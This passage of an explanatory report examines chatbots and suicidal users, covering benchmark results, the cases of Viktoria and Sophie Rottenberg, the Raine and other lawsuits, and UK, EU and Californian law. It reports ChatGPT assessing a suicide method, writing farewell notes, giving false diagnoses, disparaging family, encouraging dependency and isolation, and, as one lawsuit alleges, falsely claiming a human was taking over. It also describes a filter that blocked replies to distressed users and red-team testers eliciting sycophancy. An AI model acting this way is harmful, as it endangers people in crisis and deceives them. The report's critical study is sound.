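Models may fall short because their judgement differs from the clinicians', rather than because they lack ability. Rein and colleagues showed models their own inadequate replies beside replies that met the requirement they had missed. Most models could tell which reply met the requirement when given its wording, but without the wording they usually chose their own reply as better. Such cases accounted for 85% of the lost marks in that experiment. Developers could presumably train models to follow the clinicians more closely, but the experiment cannot show whose judgement was clinically right.

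DistressBench also found that a poorly targeted filter stopped one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from returning any text in 7.5% of attempts. This happened in 34.2% of attempts at conversations with escalating distress but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues could not determine whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and the consumer app may behave differently. A test that treats every refusal as safe would count these empty responses as successes.

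### What can simulated users show?

Simulated users let researchers study dangerous replies without exposing anyone in crisis to them. They also allow fair comparisons, because researchers can test GPT-4o and each of its successors many times with the same invented person and problem, whereas real conversations all differ. This is why the evidence that models have improved is fairly strong.

The evidence about real-world harm is much weaker. A simulated user cannot feel worse after a cruel remark, ring a helpline or show the chat to her mother. The tests also cannot establish how often bad replies occur, because their designers favour hard cases. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent received a seriously harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. The true share could be 0.01% or several percent, and simulations cannot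 determine it.

Another problem is that the user's messages in DistressBench are scripted. They stay the same whatever the model writes, so the test can't show whether a reply calms someone or draws them further in. Transluce's simulated users could respond to the model, but its totals imply an average of only about 20 messages per conversation, counting both sides, and Viktoria could have sent that many in one sitting.

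Rein and colleagues collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make a small Google model misbehave and succeeded in 18. The model was sycophantic in the face of a crisis in 15 of the conversations and encouraged emotional dependency and isolation in 10. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, these numbers do not predict what an ordinary user would experience. The labels also apply to whole conversations, so they do not show whether the model got worse as the chat went on.

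### Viktoria's conversations, failure by failure

The two outside evaluations covered models released before ChatGPT moved to GPT-6, so they can only suggest how it would answer Viktoria today. Viktoria was explicit about suicide, which should help. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported on 300 role plays that clinicians had designed for the company Mpathic, in which models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

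Replies like the worst one Viktoria received, which assessed a suicide method, now look rare. Transluce almost never saw newer models facilitate suicide, its term for a similar kind of reply. OpenAI's own scores on self-harm instructions also improved, though 11% of replies in that deliberately hard test were still unacceptable in October 2025.

The suicide note is the failure most likely to recur. Newer models still sometimes write farewell notes, especially when the request looks like an ordinary writing task. But Viktoria had told ChatGPT that she did not want to leave a note. The published findings on notes cover cases where users asked for help writing one, so they do not show how often a model would offer a note to a user who did not want one.

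Newer chatbots also seem unlikely to omit crisis referrals entirely, as ChatGPT did in the extracts the BBC saw. But DistressBench doesn't measure how good those referrals would be in Poland. It assumed American crisis services, so a model could score well by recommending a helpline that is no use to someone in Warsaw.

ChatGPT's requests that Viktoria keep writing are harder to judge. OpenAI reported that compliance in difficult conversations about emotional reliance rose from 50% to 97% between the two versions of GPT-5, and that clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the newer version than from GPT-4o. But one of the improved replies OpenAI published, to a frightened user with delusions, also contains the words "Let's keep talking." Because that reply also recommends a professional, a trusted friend and a crisis line, a test cannot count every such invitation as a failure. Neither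 OpenAI nor DistressBench published a separate rate for replies that disparage a user's family.

Newer models seldom endorse suicide, but they are still weak at suggesting practical steps to reduce distress. The median model in DistressBench met fewer than half of the requirements for such steps. ChatGPT's plan for a passive life without purpose had the same weakness.

Tests have largely not measured whether newer chatbots make false diagnoses like the one ChatGPT gave Viktoria. DistressBench checked whether models made clear that they were not clinicians and could not replace professional care, and the median model met only 8.3% of those requirements. But leaving out a disclaimer is a much smaller fault than telling a 20-year-old that her brain is malfunctioning, and a model could include the disclaimer and still make the diagnosis.

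## What do chatbot companies owe to vulnerable adults?

Viktoria was 20 when she discussed suicide with ChatGPT, too old for many of the protections that chatbot companies have since added. OpenAI's parental controls and age-prediction system and Character.AI's ban are all meant for under-18s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the company's approach to everyone else as "Treat our adult users like adults", according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). This means giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm.

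Hardly anyone would defend ChatGPT's assessment of a suicide method. The disagreement is over what an adult in Viktoria's position should get instead.

### Should a chatbot keep talking to a suicidal user?

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's safety group, told Tuquero (2025) that mentioning a hotline while the conversation continues does not interrupt harmful engagement. Torney and Lizzie Irwin of the Center for Humane Technology want companies to stop chatbots from holding conversations about mental health crises. The psychiatrist Allen Frances also thinks suicidal patients should not use chatbots, because their tendency to validate users can turn impulses into action. If safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages, stopping early also ends the conversation before the safeguards fail.

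Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide and runs Speaking of Suicide, worries that someone who has worked up the nerve to disclose suicidal thoughts may feel rejected if a chatbot refuses to discuss them, and that treating the subject as forbidden encourages secrecy. She cites a study in which only 45% of people who died by suicide had let anyone know, directly or indirectly, that they were considering it. Freedenthal would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if developers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide.

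Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention non-profit, proposes a compromise between these positions in Psychiatric Times' *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025). She wants chatbots to act as "bridges" that judge how urgent the danger is, help the person through the next ten minutes and connect them to a crisis line, becoming more insistent on human contact as distress rises. This seems better than ending the conversation abruptly, which could leave someone alone at the worst moment. But it depends on the chatbot recognising the danger and on a trained person being available to take over.

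Falsely telling a user that a human is taking over would be worse than offering no handover. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, summarised a lawsuit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide in July 2025. The parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human, but connected him to nobody and continued the conversation itself.

### Should the company alert someone?

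Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist knew that she was suicidal, but she had told ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist called Harry. NPR reported that the chat log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT advised Sophie to seek professional help and gave her the number of a crisis line, which it did not do for Viktoria in the published extracts. It also wrote the note Sophie left for her parents, after refusing twice. In the Psychiatric Times account, her mother, Laura Reiley, said Sophie had asked it to improve her note, so it is unclear how much of the text was Sophie's own.

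Whiteside read the log and thought ChatGPT had answered Sophie's requests without responding to her state of mind. It never explored why she did not want to tell her therapist. Reiley believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have known more about her distress, and Sophie might be alive. That is possible, but many people hide suicidal thoughts from everyone. Freedenthal cites another study in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied considering it within the previous week.

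The case for alerts would be just as strong if Reiley were wrong about that. Sophie was living with her parents, one of them a psychologist who studies depression, and they were already trying to help her, but they didn't know what she had told ChatGPT. A human therapist can usually break confidentiality when a client is in imminent danger, and it is hard to see why a company whose product plays that role should have no similar duty.

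The main argument against alerts is privacy, OpenAI's stated reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Fear of an alert might also stop people from disclosing anything. One of Freedenthal's readers, who had lost her partner to suicide, wrote that ChatGPT had saved her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal without someone calling the police. Whiteside's coalition of suicide-prevention experts has urged developers to avoid "carceral responses", which rely on police or confinement.

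Users may object even when nobody contacts the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them by letting outside companies review conversations without consent. If OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million users a week is roughly right, a wide alert system would need people to review about 170,000 cases a day, counting each user once.

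Trusted Contact avoids much of this conflict because the user chooses in advance who may receive an alert. But Holly Wilcox, the suicide-prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that a user can open another account, and that a chosen contact who ignores the invitation may add to the user's distress. She also objected that the feature puts the responsibility back on the user. Sophie's mother thinks her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart, so Sophie might never have named anyone.

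Wilcox would prefer a trained person to join the conversation. Freedenthal wants companies to employ mental health professionals who can take over when someone intends to act soon. This would have suited Sophie better than a message to her parents, since she could have spoken to a human without first telling her family. It would cost money and still require someone to read the chat. For an adult, though, offering human help inside the conversation is less intrusive than alerting a relative or the police, so it makes sense to try it first.

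### Is warm, engaging design itself the hazard?

Viktoria told the BBC that she and ChatGPT "had such a friendly communication", and she found its informal answers amusing. Critics see that friendliness as part of the danger. Frances accuses OpenAI of making engagement nearly its only priority and argues that a safer chatbot would be less attractive and much less profitable. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that the business model is to keep users engaged for as long as possible.

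OpenAI denies that it designs ChatGPT to hold people's attention. But according to Tuquero, the company's August 2024 report on GPT-4o warned that users might form social relationships with the model and need less human contact. On 14 October 2025, three weeks before the BBC's story, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, would relax its restrictions, and would let users have a chatbot that acted like a friend if they wanted one.

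Some people credit these same qualities with keeping them alive. One woman told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her from killing herself several times. Another, a software engineer and mother, said she showed it her suicide note and it argued against each of her reasons for dying, using what she had told it in earlier conversations. Families suing OpenAI now blame this memory, among other features, for users' dependence on ChatGPT.

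Freedenthal also cites two surveys. In one, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. The other surveyed nearly 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot. Two thirds said it had helped, and 2.9% said it had not.

These reports deserve some weight, but they cannot show that chatbots save more lives than they endanger. People who died could not answer, and those who had stopped using a chatbot because it upset them were probably less likely to take part. Survivors also cannot know what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone may also enjoy a chatbot that is drawing them away from other people, as Viktoria seems to have done for a while. Lawsuits have the opposite bias because they come from the worst outcomes, so neither kind of evidence can establish how often chatbots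 help or harm people.

A chatbot can also be warm without trying to keep the user talking to it. Whiteside wants a chatbot to create a sense of connection and then use that connection to guide the person towards someone they know. ChatGPT told Viktoria that if she did not want to contact anyone personally, she could write to it. That offer was also warm, but it made avoiding other people easier. A colder chatbot would not necessarily fix this, and might lose some of the users who now confide in nobody else.

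### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt to establish legal responsibility on these grounds is the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide that April. Much of their case would apply equally to an adult.

The Raines claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a family does not have to prove carelessness if it can show that a defect caused the harm.

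The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to deepen users' dependence, citing a memory feature that was on by default, language that imitated empathy, and flattering replies. The parents also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. They say the company's rules required the model to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only to "take extra care" with suicide.

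The parents also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse conversations about suicide. The old rule, as their complaint reproduces it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every mention of suicide, so the change may have been less drastic than they suggest.

Their strongest evidence on testing comes from OpenAI. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The longer tests may also have contained harder requests. Even so, a perfect score on single messages is weak evidence of how the model behaves when people use it for hours.

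OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it argued that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. NBC News' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* adds that the company blamed the harm partly on Adam's failure to heed warnings and partly on other people's failure to respond to his obvious distress. The company also said he had tried to get around the safeguards.

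Adam's history matters to causation, but it does not settle the case. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, not whether it was the only one. OpenAI can argue that a long-standing illness would have led to his suicide anyway. The parents can answer that people with such a history are the users a chatbot should be most careful not to encourage. Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, so the parents will probably also have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen Adam's.

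OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use is weaker. The terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, bypassing its safeguards, and using it as a minor without a parent's permission. Adam's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The company trains its models to respond to suicidal users, so it expects such users to write to ChatGPT. A contract term is also a poor safeguard for someone in crisis. The rule about self-harm would have applied to Viktoria, but not the one about parental permission.

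The 100 referrals are a more serious defence because they suggest that some safeguards worked. But they don't cancel out harmful replies in the same conversations, and a court would have to consider both. Judging by the published extracts, OpenAI could not offer the same defence for Viktoria's chats. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It later added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

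### The other suits against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025, the day of the BBC's report, seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reported that they blamed ChatGPT for several suicides and psychological injuries. Four of the suits concerned deaths, and three came from survivors, who alleged harms such as delusions. Six of the seven users were adults, and the seventh, Amaurie Lacey, was 17.

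The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought these seven suits, the Raines' suit and four others into one coordinated proceeding on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge found the cases complex and suitable for joint handling, but that finding does not address whether the allegations are true. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerged.

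The proceeding had grown to 33 cases by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Lebanese plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. His suit shows that a family outside the United States can file such a claim in California, though the claim may not succeed.

A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service. If courts agree, the families could not claim strict product liability and would have to rely on claims such as negligence. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, a federal judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026), but the ruling does not bind California's courts. OpenAI may also argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected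 by the constitutional right to free speech or by Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what others post. The Section 230 argument looks difficult because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, and they include suicide among the harms. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. These claims, like the families', are still unproven. But a case about misleading safety claims may not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which could make it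 easier to win than the families' cases.

### What do British, European and Californian laws require?

John Carr, who has advised the British government on online safety, told the BBC it was "utterly unacceptable" to release chatbots with such tragic consequences for young people's mental health. He thought new legislation let Britain hold companies to account, but that the regulator, Ofcom, lacked the resources to use its powers quickly. He also said governments were hesitating to regulate AI, just as they had with the internet.

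The main laws differ in whether they cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT and whether they protect adults.

| Law | General chatbot? | Adult users? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Partly, depending on its features | Yes, mainly from illegal content | Illegal-content duties from March 2025 |
| EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, for certain vulnerabilities | February 2025 |
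| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Yes for ChatGPT, though perhaps not every function | Yes | ChatGPT added in August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, as software | Yes | 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Probably | Yes, for its suicide protocol | January 2026 |

Carr's complaint about enforcement depends on the Online Safety Act applying to chatbots, and the Act covers only some of them. Ofcom said in a November 2024 open letter that the Act covers generative AI tools that search the web or let users share content with one another. A private exchange with a chatbot that does neither could fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by extending the Act's illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

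That extension would still give adults only limited protection. Encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in Britain, but the offence requires intent, and a company can argue that it had none. Parliament also dropped proposed duties to protect adults from legal but harmful content, which would probably include false diagnoses and disparaging remarks about a user's mother. British law would not have helped Viktoria, who was living in Poland.

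The EU's AI Act did apply there in July 2025. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this seriously distorts their behaviour, whether or not that is the system's purpose, and is likely to cause significant harm. Viktoria, a refugee who was mentally ill and had lost her job, might well qualify as vulnerable. It would be harder to show that ChatGPT exploited her vulnerability rather than responded badly to it. Fines for breaking the ban also became available only in August 2025, after the messages the BBC reported.

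The Digital Services Act regulates a company's systems more than individual conversations. Services in its strictest tier must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. These duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they are only now taking effect for ChatGPT. Whether they cover replies that involve no web search may also be disputed.

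The new Product Liability Directive could matter most to a future user in Viktoria's position. It explicitly treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These powers would help a family like Viktoria's, which never received OpenAI's findings.

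The new directive will not help Viktoria, because it covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A Polish claim over the 2025 messages would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or older product rules, whose application to software is disputed. Companies may also resist claims under the new directive by arguing that harmful text is information, not a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar distinction in 2021, when it ruled that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product.

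California's SB 243 is more specific. It covers "companion chatbots", defined as those that give human-like replies and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. ChatGPT probably fits, although OpenAI could argue that it is a general tool. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for more than that.

The law requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The protocol must cover adults, while regular break reminders and limits on sexual content are for minors. People injured by a violation can sue. The law therefore requires the referral that was missing from Viktoria's published chats, though Sophie Rottenberg had received one. It does not require the chatbot to end the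 conversation or the company to alert anyone.
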